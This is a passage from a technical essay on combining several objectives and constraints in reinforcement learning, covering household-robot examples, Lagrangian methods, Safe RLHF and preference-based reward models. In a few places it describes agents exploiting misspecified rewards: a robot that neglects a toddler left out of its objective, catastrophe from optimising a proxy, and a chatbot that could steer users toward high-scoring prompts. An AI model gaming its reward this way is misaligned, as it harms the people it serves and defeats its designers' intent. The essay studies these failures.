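When α is close to 0, the score is close to the average of the two totals, and when α is large, it is close to the smaller one. At α = 0.01, the policy (10, 0) scores 4.75 and beats (4, 4), which scores 4. At α = 0.1, (10, 0) scores 2.69 and loses.

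A serious fault of this formula is that the robot can improve its score by giving the owner less help, even though her father still gets none. At α = 1, the policy (10, 0) scores about 0.0005, while (1, 0) scores 0.27. The formula −(1/α) ln(e^(−αJ₁) + e^(−αJ₂)) also approaches the minimum as α grows, but it always rises when either total does.

Skalse and Abate sketch a way to train an agent on any smooth rule of this sort. The agent estimates its current totals, works out how much the score would rise if each total rose slightly, uses those rates as weights for its next training step, and then repeats the process. Each step uses a weighted sum, but with a well-behaved soft minimum the weights keep shifting towards whichever objective has the lowest total. Skalse and Abate leave the full algorithm to later work.

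*Thresholded lexical ordering* ranks policies by the first total, counted only up to a threshold, and breaks ties by the second. If the owner needs 4 units of help, the robot picks (4, 4) from the three policies. If she needs 4.1, only (10, 0) is enough, so an increase of 0.1 in her need cuts her father's total from 4 to 0. Randomising would avoid this jump on average, though not on each day.

The method can also go wrong when the robot decides hour by hour. If the owner has already had her 4 units but the learning algorithm applies the threshold only to future help, the robot will try to give her another 4 before it considers her father. Adding a running total to the state fixes this, but gives the robot more states to learn about.

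### Learning each objective from judgements

These methods usually assume that somebody has already written a correct reward for each objective. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead learns the rewards from people's comparisons. The agent first explores without a goal, to collect varied behaviour. Several teachers, who may want different things, then each compare pairs of short clips, and the method fits a separate reward model to each teacher's answers. Finally, the agent trains six policies, each on its own weighted sum of the learned rewards. The last two stages repeat. Whenever a reward model changes, the method recalculates the rewards for all stored experience so that no policy trains on outdated ones.

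Adikari and colleagues tested this on a simulated lunar lander, two running robots and a robot arm that closes a drawer. Computer programs played the teachers. One preferred fast running, for example, and the other preferred low effort. On Hopper, the one-legged running robot, their method's hypervolume was 3.67 million, compared with 2.27 million for PbMORL, a rival method that fits one reward model to everyone's answers. On the other three tasks, the two methods were within a standard deviation of each other. The learned rewards for individual states matched the true rewards' ranking closely on Hopper, with a correlation of 0.945, but only moderately on the drawer task, at 0.520.

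Agents that pooled all the answers in one model, or averaged the learned rewards, made almost no progress. Adikari and colleagues take this as evidence against reducing conflicting objectives to one number, but their scoring favours methods with several policies. Each teacher's score comes from whichever of the six policies suits that teacher best, so a set of policies could score well even if none were a good compromise. An agent with one policy has to serve both teachers with it. PbMORL is a fairer comparison because it also trained six policies, and LEMUR's hypervolume was clearly better than PbMORL's only on Hopper. The test with human teachers was small, with the researchers themselves giving 200 answers each.

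Asking about one objective at a time requires the designer to know whom to ask about each objective. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) show one expert two courses of events and allow four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. Many existing methods discard pairs that the expert can't decide between. Drago and colleagues treat "incomparable" as information, because it suggests that each option is better on a different objective.

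Their model calculates a score for each answer and makes higher-scoring answers more likely. If δ lists the differences between the two options on *d* objectives, the scores for "first is better" and "second is better" are half the sum of the differences and minus half that sum. "Equally good" has a constant score α. "Incomparable" has the score

γ√d × (standard deviation of δ) + β

where γ sets how strongly conflict counts (it is not a discount factor here) and β is another constant. Take two objectives with α and γ at 1 and β at 0. If the first option is ahead by 3 on both, the model predicts "first is better" with a probability of 84%. If it is ahead by 3 on one and behind by 3 on the other, the model predicts "incomparable" with a probability of 94%.

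Drago and colleagues prove that this extra answer makes learning harder. With two or more objectives, no model that treats all four answers sensibly has a convex (single-bowl-shaped) training loss. Training can therefore settle on a poor solution even when the expert's answers support a better one. They also assume the designer knows how many objectives there are.

### Several scores for one chatbot answer

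A chatbot's answer can be helpful and harmful at the same time, and developers often train separate reward models for the two qualities and add their scores. An answer that scores 5 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness then ties with one that scores 1 for each. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, change the harmlessness score before adding it. They borrow the idea from economics, where another loaf of bread matters a great deal to a starving person and hardly at all to someone with plenty. With the settings they chose, a harmlessness score *r* counts as

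ln(1 + r) if r is above 0, and 2r otherwise

The first answer now totals 5 − 6 = −1 and the second 1 + 0.69 = 1.69. Each total is still a scalar reward. Because the change applies to each answer before any averaging, it resembles fairness within an episode, which a single reward number can express.

They trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, with and without the change, and had other language models compare the answers. The judges called the changed model's answers less harmful in 75% of the comparisons that weren't ties, or 61% if each tie counts as half a win. So the changed model won about 33% of the comparisons, lost about 11% and tied about 56%. Helpfulness was about even, at 52%.

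The method protects less against severe harm than the comparison with starvation suggests. Below zero, each extra unit of harm lowers the combined score by the same 2 points, so a sufficiently helpful answer can still make up for any amount of harm. The position of zero is also a problem, because a reward model's scores are determined only up to an added constant. That constant doesn't change the ranking of answers when the scores are added, but here it affects which answers fall below the threshold.

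In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) keep the weighted sum but choose its weights by formula. Their reward model rates each answer on ten safety rules, such as respecting privacy and avoiding toxic language. They found that rules whose ratings were spread more evenly over the scale predicted people's preferences less well, with a correlation as strong as −0.96 in one dataset. They therefore give rule *k* a weight proportional to exp(−Hₖ/2), where Hₖ is the entropy of its ratings, a measure of how evenly spread they are.

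These weights reflect how reliable a rule seems to be, not how bad it is to break it. If one rule's entropy is 0.5 and another's is 1.5, the first counts 1.65 times as much, whether it concerns rude language or instructions for a weapon. A rule that gave every answer the same rating would have zero entropy and therefore the largest possible weight, although it could never rank one answer above another.

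Even well-chosen weights can lose their effect during training. One common method samples several answers to each prompt, adds up each answer's rewards, subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. If a group has two answers with totals of 0 and 1, this normalisation turns them into −1 and +1. Totals of 0 and 2 also become −1 and +1, so an answer that meets two requirements gets the same score as one that meets only one. If the method normalises each reward separately before adding them, the answer that meets both gets +2.

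Normalising rewards within a group also removes information about severity. A harmless answer and a mildly rude one might score 0 and −1, while a harmless answer and a disastrous one score 0 and −1,000. In groups of two, normalisation turns both pairs into +1 and −1. Normalising each reward separately doesn't help if the same reward covers both harms, because dividing by the standard deviation still removes the difference in scale. Larger groups preserve the relative sizes of gaps among answers to the same prompt, but not across prompts.

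### Objectives that nobody listed

All these rules combine objectives that somebody remembered to include. Leaving one out has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. Suppose the robot has 12 hours a day to divide between cooking, cleaning and watching a toddler, and each task is worth the logarithm of the hours it gets. The designer lists only cooking and cleaning. At first the robot spends most of its time with the toddler, and training gradually moves that time to the other tasks:

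| Hours cooking | Hours cleaning | Hours watching the toddler | Value of the listed tasks | Value of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 2.30 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| 5.95 | 5.95 | 0.1 | 3.57 | 1.26 |
| 5.995 | 5.995 | 0.01 | 3.58 | −1.02 |

The early changes make the family better off, so the reward seems to work. The last changes barely improve the cooking and cleaning, and they leave the toddler alone for nearly the whole day. A vector reward with entries for cooking and cleaning would do no better, since every policy in its Pareto set gives the toddler no time.

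Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) examine whether such mistakes lead to catastrophe in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They cite earlier papers that describe catastrophic scenarios, including one by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2020), but consider it unclear whether those scenarios are easy to avoid. They also observe that most published examples of agents exploiting a flawed reward are harmless. Their paper sets out conditions under which a capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes will cause a catastrophe.

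Marklund and colleagues model a designer whose true reward is too complex to write down, so the agent maximises a proxy, and it knows its environment well enough to do so fully. They compare two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot with an untrained network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but safe. A superintelligent robot that maximised a randomly chosen reward function might rearrange the world into something nobody could live in. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between these two outcomes. Under their conditions, a proxy that avoids catastrophe would have to contain more information about the designer's wishes than she could practically supply. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces something valuable, much as the family would do best if training stopped at four hours for each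 task.

How much this should worry a designer depends on whether the result's conditions hold in the real world. Marklund and colleagues consider settings where the vast majority of possible outcomes are close to worthless, so optimizing hard for a slightly wrong objective almost always ends badly. The result also applies to objectives that stay fixed. Vamplew and colleagues would let overseers add a missing objective after something goes wrong, which works only if the family can recover from the harm.

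Including the toddler in the reward isn't enough either, if the weight on her supervision is too small. With weights of 1 for cooking, 1 for cleaning and 0.01 for the toddler, the highest-scoring division of the day gives her less than four minutes. A designer who can't say how much an hour of supervision is worth compared with an hour of cooking may still know how many hours the toddler needs, and could require that minimum directly.

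## Constraints on reward maximisation

A designer who requires a minimum amount of supervision has given the robot a *constrained decision process*. The robot still maximises one reward, but the expected totals of one or more other rewards must reach set thresholds. If V₀ is a policy's expected total of the main reward, and V₁ to Vₙ are its expected totals of the others, the robot must

maximise V₀ subject to Vᵢ ≥ θᵢ for each i from 1 to n

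A cap on harm has the same form, because keeping the expected number of scuffs at or below 2 is the same as keeping its negative at or above −2.

If the toddler needs 4 hours of supervision, the robot divides the other 8 equally between cooking and cleaning, which was the best division for the family. The designer doesn't have to say what an hour of supervision is worth, but her limit implies a value. At 4 hours each, a little more cooking or cleaning adds value at a rate of 0.25 per hour, so a reward of 0.25 for each hour of supervision would lead to the same division. If such a reward could always replace a limit, constraints would add nothing to a scalar reward.

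### From limits to prices

The standard way to look for such prices is the *Lagrangian*. It adds each constraint's surplus to the main total, multiplied by a price λᵢ called a *multiplier*, which is never negative:

L = V₀ + λ₁(V₁ − θ₁) + … + λₙ(Vₙ − θₙ)

With fixed multipliers, maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with the weighted reward R₀ + λ₁R₁ + … + λₙRₙ. To find the multipliers, we can imagine a game in which the robot picks a policy to make L large, and an opponent then picks multipliers to make L small. If the policy misses a threshold, the opponent can make L as low as it likes by raising the multiplier for that threshold. If the policy meets every threshold, the opponent can do no better than set the multipliers to 0, which leaves V₀. The robot's best policy therefore solves the constrained problem.

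A designer who knows the right multipliers still cannot always drop the constraints and give the robot only the weighted reward. The computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári shows why in a 2020 blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. His robot starts in a left or a right state. In the right state it can only stay, which gives 1 on both the main reward and the constrained one. In the left state, staying gives 0 on both, while moving right gives 1 on the main reward and −1 on the constrained one. The discount factor γ is 0, so only the first step counts, and the constrained total must be at least 0.

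Suppose the robot has a 75% chance of starting on the left and stays there with probability *p*. Its totals are

V₀ = 0.75(1 − p) + 0.25 = 1 − 0.75p

V₁ = −0.75(1 − p) + 0.25 = 0.75p − 0.5

The constraint requires *p* to be at least 2/3. Since V₀ falls as *p* rises, the best policy stays with probability exactly 2/3. The right multiplier is 1, because lowering the threshold by 0.01 would let the robot earn 0.01 more.

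| Chance of staying on the left | Main reward | Constrained reward | Weighted total, multiplier 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2/3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Under the weighted reward, moving from the left gives 1 − 1 = 0, the same as staying, so every policy ties. The right policy is optimal, but a learning algorithm could just as easily settle on always moving, which breaks the constraint. With a multiplier slightly below 1 the robot always moves, and with one slightly above 1 it always stays and gets half the reward it could.

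Szepesvári adds that if at least one policy meets all *n* constraints, some optimal policy randomises in at most *n* states. Engineers may still object to a self-driving car that chooses at random, because its decisions are hard to explain or account for. But finding a policy that meets the constraints without randomising can be extremely hard. Suppose a robot in a three-room house earns 1 each time it leaves the kitchen, γ is 0.5, and two constraints together force its discounted total to be exactly 8/7. Without randomising, the robot must return to the kitchen every three steps, visiting each other room once on the way. Deciding whether a house with many rooms allows such a round trip is NP-hard.

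The best policy in the two-state example also depends on where the robot is likely to start. If it starts on the left 60% of the time, it should stay there with probability 1/3, and if it always starts on the left, it should always stay. Runs that start on the right earn more of the constrained reward than the constraint requires, so the robot can earn less of it in runs that start on the left.

### Multipliers that never settle

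Designers rarely know the right multipliers in advance, so training algorithms adjust them. After each batch of experience, the algorithm raises a multiplier if the robot missed that threshold and lowers it if the robot exceeded it:

new λᵢ = max(0, λᵢ − η × (average of Rᵢ − cᵢ))

Here cᵢ is the required average per step and η is the size of the adjustment.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) uses a monitoring task to show that this process may never settle. In our house, the task would be to patrol a hall and two bedrooms. From the hall the robot must enter one of the bedrooms, and from a bedroom it can return to the hall or stay. It must spend at least a third of its time in each bedroom and as much of the rest as possible in the hall. A robot that chooses each move by tossing a fair coin spends exactly a third of its time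 in each place, which is the best it can do.

The weighted reward is 1 in the hall, λ₁ in the first bedroom and λ₂ in the second. If both multipliers are below 1, the robot returns to the hall whenever it can, so it spends only half its time in the two bedrooms combined. If λ₁ is above 1 and higher than λ₂, it stays in the first bedroom forever. If both are exactly 1, every policy earns the same reward. During training, the robot avoids a bedroom until that room's multiplier passes 1, then enters and stays until the multipliers have shifted again. The average over all of training is correct, but an engineer who stopped at any moment and installed the latest policy would probably get a robot that never visits one of the bedrooms.

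The paper's remedy is to put the multipliers into the state. The agent learns what to do for every combination of multipliers, which continue to be updated while it works. Each multiplier then records how far the robot has fallen behind in one room. Assuming that some policy exceeds every threshold by a margin, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages meet every threshold with probability 1, and that the main reward comes close to the best possible if the updates are small. They tested an agent that had to spend 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and it met all the requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

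An engineer could instead deploy the average of all the policies from training. This works when the policy is a small table of probabilities, but averaging the parameters of two neural networks doesn't generally average their behaviour. Szepesvári suggests updating the multipliers much faster than the policy. He says nearly all published methods that update the two at different speeds update the policy faster, which makes it swing between extremes. His approach converged slowly in a very simple simulation, and he had not seen a complete proof that it works.

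A more recent method keeps the reward function fixed. In *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) add the running total of violations, *z*, to the state and subtract the increase in a potential Φ(*z*) at each step. The intermediate terms cancel, as in potential-based shaping, but the final potential remains, so the agent maximises its total reward minus the final Φ(*z*). The penalty for one more violation starts at zero and rises to a ceiling. They prove that in small, finite problems the total violation after *T* steps grows roughly as √*T*, so the average violation per step shrinks towards zero.

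None of these guarantees stops the robot from leaving one bedroom empty for a week and making up the time later.

### Rewards that change as the agent acts

Constraints belong to a larger class of goals that concern how often an agent does each thing. In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) study agents that minimise a convex, or bowl-shaped, function of these frequencies. For example, the goal might be to spend time as evenly as possible across the rooms of a house, or to match how often an expert takes each action. Zahavy and colleagues show that in general no fixed Markov reward has exactly the same optimal policies as such a goal. As in the two-state example, this is because a fixed reward always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise, while the goal may require randomising.

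A reward that changes over time can do better. A bowl-shaped function equals the highest of its tangent planes at every point, and each tangent plane is a weighted sum of frequencies, which is an ordinary reward. Zahavy and colleagues therefore alternate between two algorithms. One picks a tangent plane based on what the agent has done so far, and the other trains the agent on the corresponding reward. For even coverage of two rooms, the reward for being in a room is minus the logarithm of the share of time the agent has spent there, up to a constant. If a robot has spent three quarters of its time in the kitchen, the reward is 0.29 in the kitchen and 1.39 in the hall, so the robot goes to the hall.

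With suitable algorithms, the average of the policies over K rounds approaches the best policy, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. The title's claim that reward is enough therefore holds in the sense that the agent only ever maximises one number, although the rule that keeps changing that number is what specifies the goal.

### Do constraints break the axioms, or the axioms break constraints?

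Bowling and colleagues use an example to show that a cap on expected harm can violate independence and continuity, and it is easy to adapt to the house. (They use the same four histories for both points, but the independence example works only if one of those histories satisfies the constraint, and the continuity example works only if that same history violates it.) Suppose the designer caps the expected number of scuffs at 0.5 a day, ranks every plan within the cap above every plan over it, and ranks the plans within the cap by cups of tea.

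| Plan for the day | Expected cups | Expected scuffs | Within the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 10 | 1 | No |
| Take care | 4 | 0 | Yes |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Toss a coin: rush or do nothing | 5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Toss a coin: take care or do nothing | 2 | 0 | Yes |

Taking care is better than rushing, so independence requires the coin toss with taking care to be better than the one with rushing. But the designer prefers the coin toss with rushing because it stays within the cap and yields more tea.

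The ranking of three of these plans violates continuity. The coin toss with rushing is better than taking care, which is better than rushing for certain. Continuity requires some mixture of the best and worst plans to be as good as taking care. But the coin toss is already at the cap, so mixing in any chance of rushing for certain puts the plan over the cap and makes it worse than taking care. Without that added chance, the plan is just the coin toss, which is better than taking care, so no mixture is equally good.

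Someone who manages a fleet of robots could reasonably reply that the axioms are at fault, because her repainting budget pays for the average number of scuffs over thousands of days. That reply is less convincing for a single day. If the coin lands heads, the robot should rush under the original plan. But if the designer applies her cap again at that point, the expected number of scuffs is 1, and she has to tell the robot to take care. She abandons the plan she preferred, even though she had planned for everything that has happened. The same problem arises with Szepesvári's robot. If it applies the constraint again once its starting position is known, it never moves from the left, and its average reward falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

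The problem is worse if the harm is a broken wrist. Someone hurt when the coin lands heads gains nothing from the fact that tails would have been harmless. This suggests that a cap on *expected* harm is useful for managing many similar cases but does a poor job of explaining what makes a single harmful act acceptable. A cap on the harm that actually occurs each day doesn't have this defect. A large penalty for any day with more than two scuffs is an ordinary utility over histories and satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. If the designer makes the rule absolute, she gives up continuity, as she would with lexical priority, but can keep independence.

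### What the limit applies to

Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, compare four kinds of limit on D, the total harm in one run. A designer can limit

- its expected value: E[D] ≤ c
- the probability that it exceeds *c*: P(D > c) ≤ α
- the expected amount by which it exceeds *c*: E[max(0, D − c)] ≤ β
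- its value in every run: D ≤ c, always

To see how they differ, we can count a scuff as 1 unit of harm, a broken wrist as 1,000 and a death as a million, with each run lasting one day.

| What the robot does each day | Expected harm at most 1 | At most a 0.1% chance of harm above 1 | Expected excess above 1 at most 0.5 | Harm never above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scuffs one wall | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
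| Scuffs two walls | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Has a 1-in-1,000 chance of breaking a wrist | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing someone | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Has a 1-in-10-million chance of killing someone | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The limit on probability rules out a robot that scuffs two walls but allows one that kills somebody every few years. It treats a death the same as a broken wrist, because both count as exceeding the limit. Jiang and colleagues turn each kind of limit into a penalty by including the harm done so far in the state. For the limit on probability, every run that goes over receives the same total penalty, however large the harm. Once the robot has broken someone's wrist, this penalty gives it no further reason to avoid killing them. A penalty proportional to the excess, which corresponds to the limit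 on expected excess, does give it that reason.

Each penalty size matches some limit α or β, but a designer who starts with a limit has to search for the matching penalty, and there may not be an exact match.

The rule that no run may exceed the limit is the strictest, and in a real house every robot would fail it. The other three allow rare disasters. In the last row of the table, a fleet of 10,000 robots would kill someone about every three years while staying well below the limit on expected harm. All four limits apply to a total that adds scuffs to deaths, so they depend on the exchange rates between harms that the designer may have hoped to avoid. She can set a separate limit for each kind of harm, but then she has to choose more thresholds.

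A limit also gives the robot no reason to do better than the limit. Suppose the designer allows a one-in-a-million risk of death per day, and the robot can choose between a route with a risk of 0.1 in a million and a slightly faster one with a risk of 0.9 in a million. It takes the faster route, even if that saves only a second. If the reward instead included a penalty for each death, the robot would weigh the extra risk against the time saved. The designer can combine a limit with a penalty, but then she still has to choose the size of the penalty.

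Some requirements concern the order of events, which a total reward cannot capture without extra memory. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe a care robot that should serve breakfast after the shower on most days and medication after breakfast, with exceptions for fasting. They state such duties in a formal logic, as conditions that must hold with at least a certain probability, and maximise an ordinary reward among the policies that satisfy them. Their algorithm finds a policy that small changes can't improve, though a very different policy might be better. They admit that a probability threshold such as 0.5 can look arbitrary, but say that engineers often derive these numbers from component failure rates and from what is acceptable in a given use. That works for a faulty gripper but is harder for a social duty,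 which has no failure rate to measure.

### Limits that nobody can meet or check

A set of limits may be impossible to meet. Suppose the owner and her father each need at least 8 hours of help a day and the robot works for 12. The constrained problem then has no solution, but an algorithm that adjusts multipliers will keep running. Both multipliers grow indefinitely, so the main reward eventually hardly matters. The robot divides its time according to how fast each multiplier grows, so the split depends on the designer's arbitrary choice of units. If she measures both people's help in hours, each gets 6 hours on average. If she measures the father's help in minutes, his shortfall is numerically 60 times as large, and so is the reward for each hour spent on him. He then gets almost exactly 8 hours and the owner gets 4.

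The designer can test whether a single constraint is achievable by first training the robot on that constraint's reward alone and seeing whether it reaches the threshold. For several constraints in a small, fully known environment, she can use a linear program to check whether all of them can be met together. In other cases, the only sign that her limits conflict may be that the multipliers never stop growing.

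Even an achievable limit can be hard to verify. If the designer allows a one-in-a-million risk of death per run and relies on test runs alone, she needs about three million runs without a death to be 95% confident that the robot meets the limit. A robot whose risk is 100 times too high still has a 37% chance of completing 10,000 runs without killing anyone.

Discounting can also hide harm. Yu and colleagues note that a limit on discounted harm may not enforce the same limit on long-run average harm. With γ at 0.9, a robot that behaves perfectly for 100 steps and then scuffs a wall at every step after that has a discounted total of less than 0.0003 scuffs.

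### Constrained training of language models

Developers often adjust chatbots by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on people's judgements scores the answers. In 2023 Dai and colleagues introduced a constrained version, called Safe RLHF. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) sets it out, a reward model *r* scores how helpful an answer *y* to a prompt *x* is, a separate cost model *c* scores how harmful it is, and training aims to

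maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d

The method adjusts a multiplier during training, so a developer sets the acceptable level of harm instead of guessing a weight. It takes a lot of computation because, as *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out, developers have to train a reward model, a cost model and the chatbot itself.

The limit applies to an average over prompts, and costs in this framework can be negative. If 99 harmless answers have a cost of −1 each and one dangerous answer has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which satisfies a limit of 0. The harmless answers offset the dangerous one, just as the runs that started on the right offset the other runs in Szepesvári's robot example.

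Later methods change the kind of limit or how it is enforced. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a safety test after training, which a model passes only if the upper confidence bound on its average cost is within the limit. Suppose 10,000 sampled answers have an average cost of −0.02 with a standard deviation of 2. The average is below a limit of 0, but the 95% upper bound is about 0.013, so the model fails. The paper reports that the method produces safe models with high probability and can improve both helpfulness and harmlessness compared with earlier methods. The experiments used three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The test makes it less likely that an unsafe model passes because of a lucky sample, but it doesn't correct for a cost model that scores a dangerous answer as harmless.

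*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several other successors. One, called RAD, compares whole distributions of cost instead of averages. In its simplest form, this comparison requires the model to be no more likely than a reference to exceed any given level of harm. This would catch the one dangerous answer in a hundred if the reference never gave such answers. Another, SafeDPO, replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. The paper's own method leaves the chatbot unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the chatbot generates an answer.

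Much of this work tests algorithms more than safety. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies its method to a language model with only 70 million parameters, using a cost model about 100 times that size. Such a test can show whether the multiplier and the policy converge, but it provides little evidence of how a widely used chatbot would behave under the same constraint.

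### Requirements that are not for sale

Any average seems too lenient for some requirements. Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, argue that helpfulness should not make a leak of private data acceptable, and that reassuring the user should not make a false answer count as good. They propose that an AI system first work out which requirements are binding in the situation, then optimise the rest. The system could also refuse, ask for clarification or refer the matter to a person.

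Such prohibitions are easier to satisfy if they cover only what the system itself does. A requirement that nobody ever build a chemical weapon may be impossible to meet, but a system that can refuse can always avoid helping to build one. Several such prohibitions can't conflict if refusing violates none of them. The drawback is that the system won't do something prohibited once, even to prevent someone else from doing it many times.

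As with lexical priority, a rule against any chance of harm forbids nearly everything, and a rule with a threshold reintroduces trade-offs. If one in 10,000 people who ask how to store a pesticide wants to poison somebody, whoever sets the threshold has to weigh the answer's usefulness to the other 9,999 against the harm that one person could do. Zhou and colleagues accept that whether a constraint applies is uncertain and partly a moral question. A hard constraint can keep the system from weighing benefits against harms in each request, but only after its designers have decided which risks are too small to count.

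## Ties and severity in reward models learned from human comparisons

Designers who don't want to set rewards by hand can try to learn them from people. Chatbot developers usually show annotators two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better, because people find that easier than giving an absolute score. The developers then train a neural network, called the reward model, to score the preferred answer higher.

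Most reward models connect scores to choices with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score of answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *d* is the gap r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂), the probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ over y₂) = σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d))

If two answers score 3 and 1, a gap of 2, the annotator should prefer the first 88% of the time. If 80 annotators in 100 prefer one answer, the best-fitting gap is ln 4, or about 1.39. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the training loss as the average of ln(1 + e^(−d)), where *d* is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's. With a gap of 2, the loss is 0.13 if the annotator chose the higher-scoring answer and 2.13 if they chose the other.

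The gap between two answers' rewards reflects how consistently people choose one over the other, which can differ from how much is at stake. The same is true of the utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to language models' choices. Suppose 99% of annotators prefer an answer to the same answer with a spelling mistake. The gap is then ln 99, or about 4.6. In another pair, one answer gives the correct dose of a medicine and the other gives ten times too much, but 10% of annotators miss the error and choose the overdose. That gap is only ln 9, or about 2.2, so by these scores the spelling mistake is about twice as bad as the overdose. If the annotators are unanimous about both pairs, no finite gap fits best, because a larger one always lowers the loss. The gaps then depend on details such as when training stops.

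### What an even split can mean

Suppose a user asks how to tell a friend some bad news, and annotators split evenly between a blunt answer and a gentle one. They may all think the answers are equally good and choose at random, or half may firmly prefer the blunt answer and half the gentle one. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the answers equal scores in both cases.

The small-improvement test can distinguish indifference from a split between two camps. Suppose we fix a clumsy sentence in the gentle answer, and 95% of annotators prefer the new version to the old one. The new version's score is then 2.94 higher, and the formula predicts that 95% will also prefer it to the blunt answer. This is plausible if everyone was indifferent between the gentle and blunt answers. But if there were two camps, about half of the annotators will still choose the blunt answer, and no set of three scores can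 fit all the comparisons.

Annotators often disagree. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites an agreement rate of about 63% between annotators on a well-known dataset of helpful and harmless answers. The paper's reward model generates many possible scores for one answer by repeatedly turning random noise into a score, as image generators turn noise into pictures. The more human judgements of an answer differ, the more likely its scores are to form separate clusters. This preserves information that a single score loses, but a developer who wants one reward still has to decide how to combine the clusters.

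### An unknown constant for every prompt

The formula uses only the score gaps between answers to the same prompt. Adding a constant *c*(*x*) to the score of every answer to prompt *x* changes neither the gaps nor the fit. The two columns of scores below therefore predict exactly the same choices.

| Prompt | Answer | One set of scores | Another set with the same fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a birthday greeting | Warm | 2 | 2 |
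| Write a birthday greeting | Rude | 0 | 0 |
| What dose should I take? | Correct dose | 1 | 11 |
| What dose should I take? | Dangerous overdose | −4 | 6 |

The overdose scores lowest in the first set but higher than a warm greeting in the second. Comparisons within each prompt cannot show which set is right, however many are made. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against treating a reward model's raw score as an absolute utility.

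This often does no damage in training, because the chatbot chooses only the answer, and the constant doesn't change which answer is best. It matters if a developer discards every training example that scores below some cutoff, or caps an average score across prompts. It could also matter in a long conversation with a reward at every turn, since the chatbot could get more reward by steering the user towards prompts with a high constant.

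One network scores all the prompts and will probably treat similar prompts alike, so in practice the constants are not arbitrary. But the comparisons can't show whether they are right. To learn whether an overdose is worse than a rude greeting, a developer has to ask annotators to compare the two directly or to rate each answer on a common scale.

### Letting annotators declare a tie

Annotators could report that two answers are equally good, but developers often discard such reports. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) starts with 3,600 comparisons. A fixed rule checks whether each system was right to attempt an answer, then whether the answer is faithful to its source, correct and complete, and the first difference decides the winner. The dataset keeps 1,220 pairs and drops the other two thirds as ties, so the reward model's training data contains no pairs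 that should score the same. Each remaining pair also counts as one win, whether the losing answer made an unsupported claim or just left something out.

Statisticians found ways to include ties decades ago. In 1967 P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed a model in which people report a tie whenever the difference they perceive is smaller than a threshold α:

P(y₁ better) = σ(d − α)

P(y₂ better) = σ(−d − α)

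P(tie) = 1 − P(y₁ better) − P(y₂ better)

In 1970 Roger Davidson proposed an alternative that leaves the odds between the two possible winners as they are in the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(y₁ better) = e^(d/2) / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + ν)

P(tie) = ν / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + ν)

The constant ν sets how common ties are. With α at ln 3 and ν at 2, both models predict that half of all comparisons between equally good answers will be ties. They differ when the gap is larger:

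| Score gap | Bradley–Terry, first wins | Rao–Kupper, first wins | Rao–Kupper, tie | Davidson, first wins | Davidson, tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 71% | 25% | 53% | 39% |
| 4 | 98% | 95% | 5% | 78% | 21% |

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) applies both models to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO scores an answer by how much likelier the chatbot has become to give it than the model it started from. A pair with a winner pushes the two scores apart, and a tie pulls them together. In the Rao–Kupper version, the loss for a tie is, apart from a constant,

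−ln σ(d − α) − ln σ(−d − α)

which is lowest when *d* is 0.

A tie model can still fail to separate indifference from disagreement. Suppose all annotators call one pair a tie, but they split evenly on another, with no ties. Because α and ν are the same for every pair, a fitted model gives both pairs a reward gap of 0 and predicts the same share of ties for each.

### Margins and reference points

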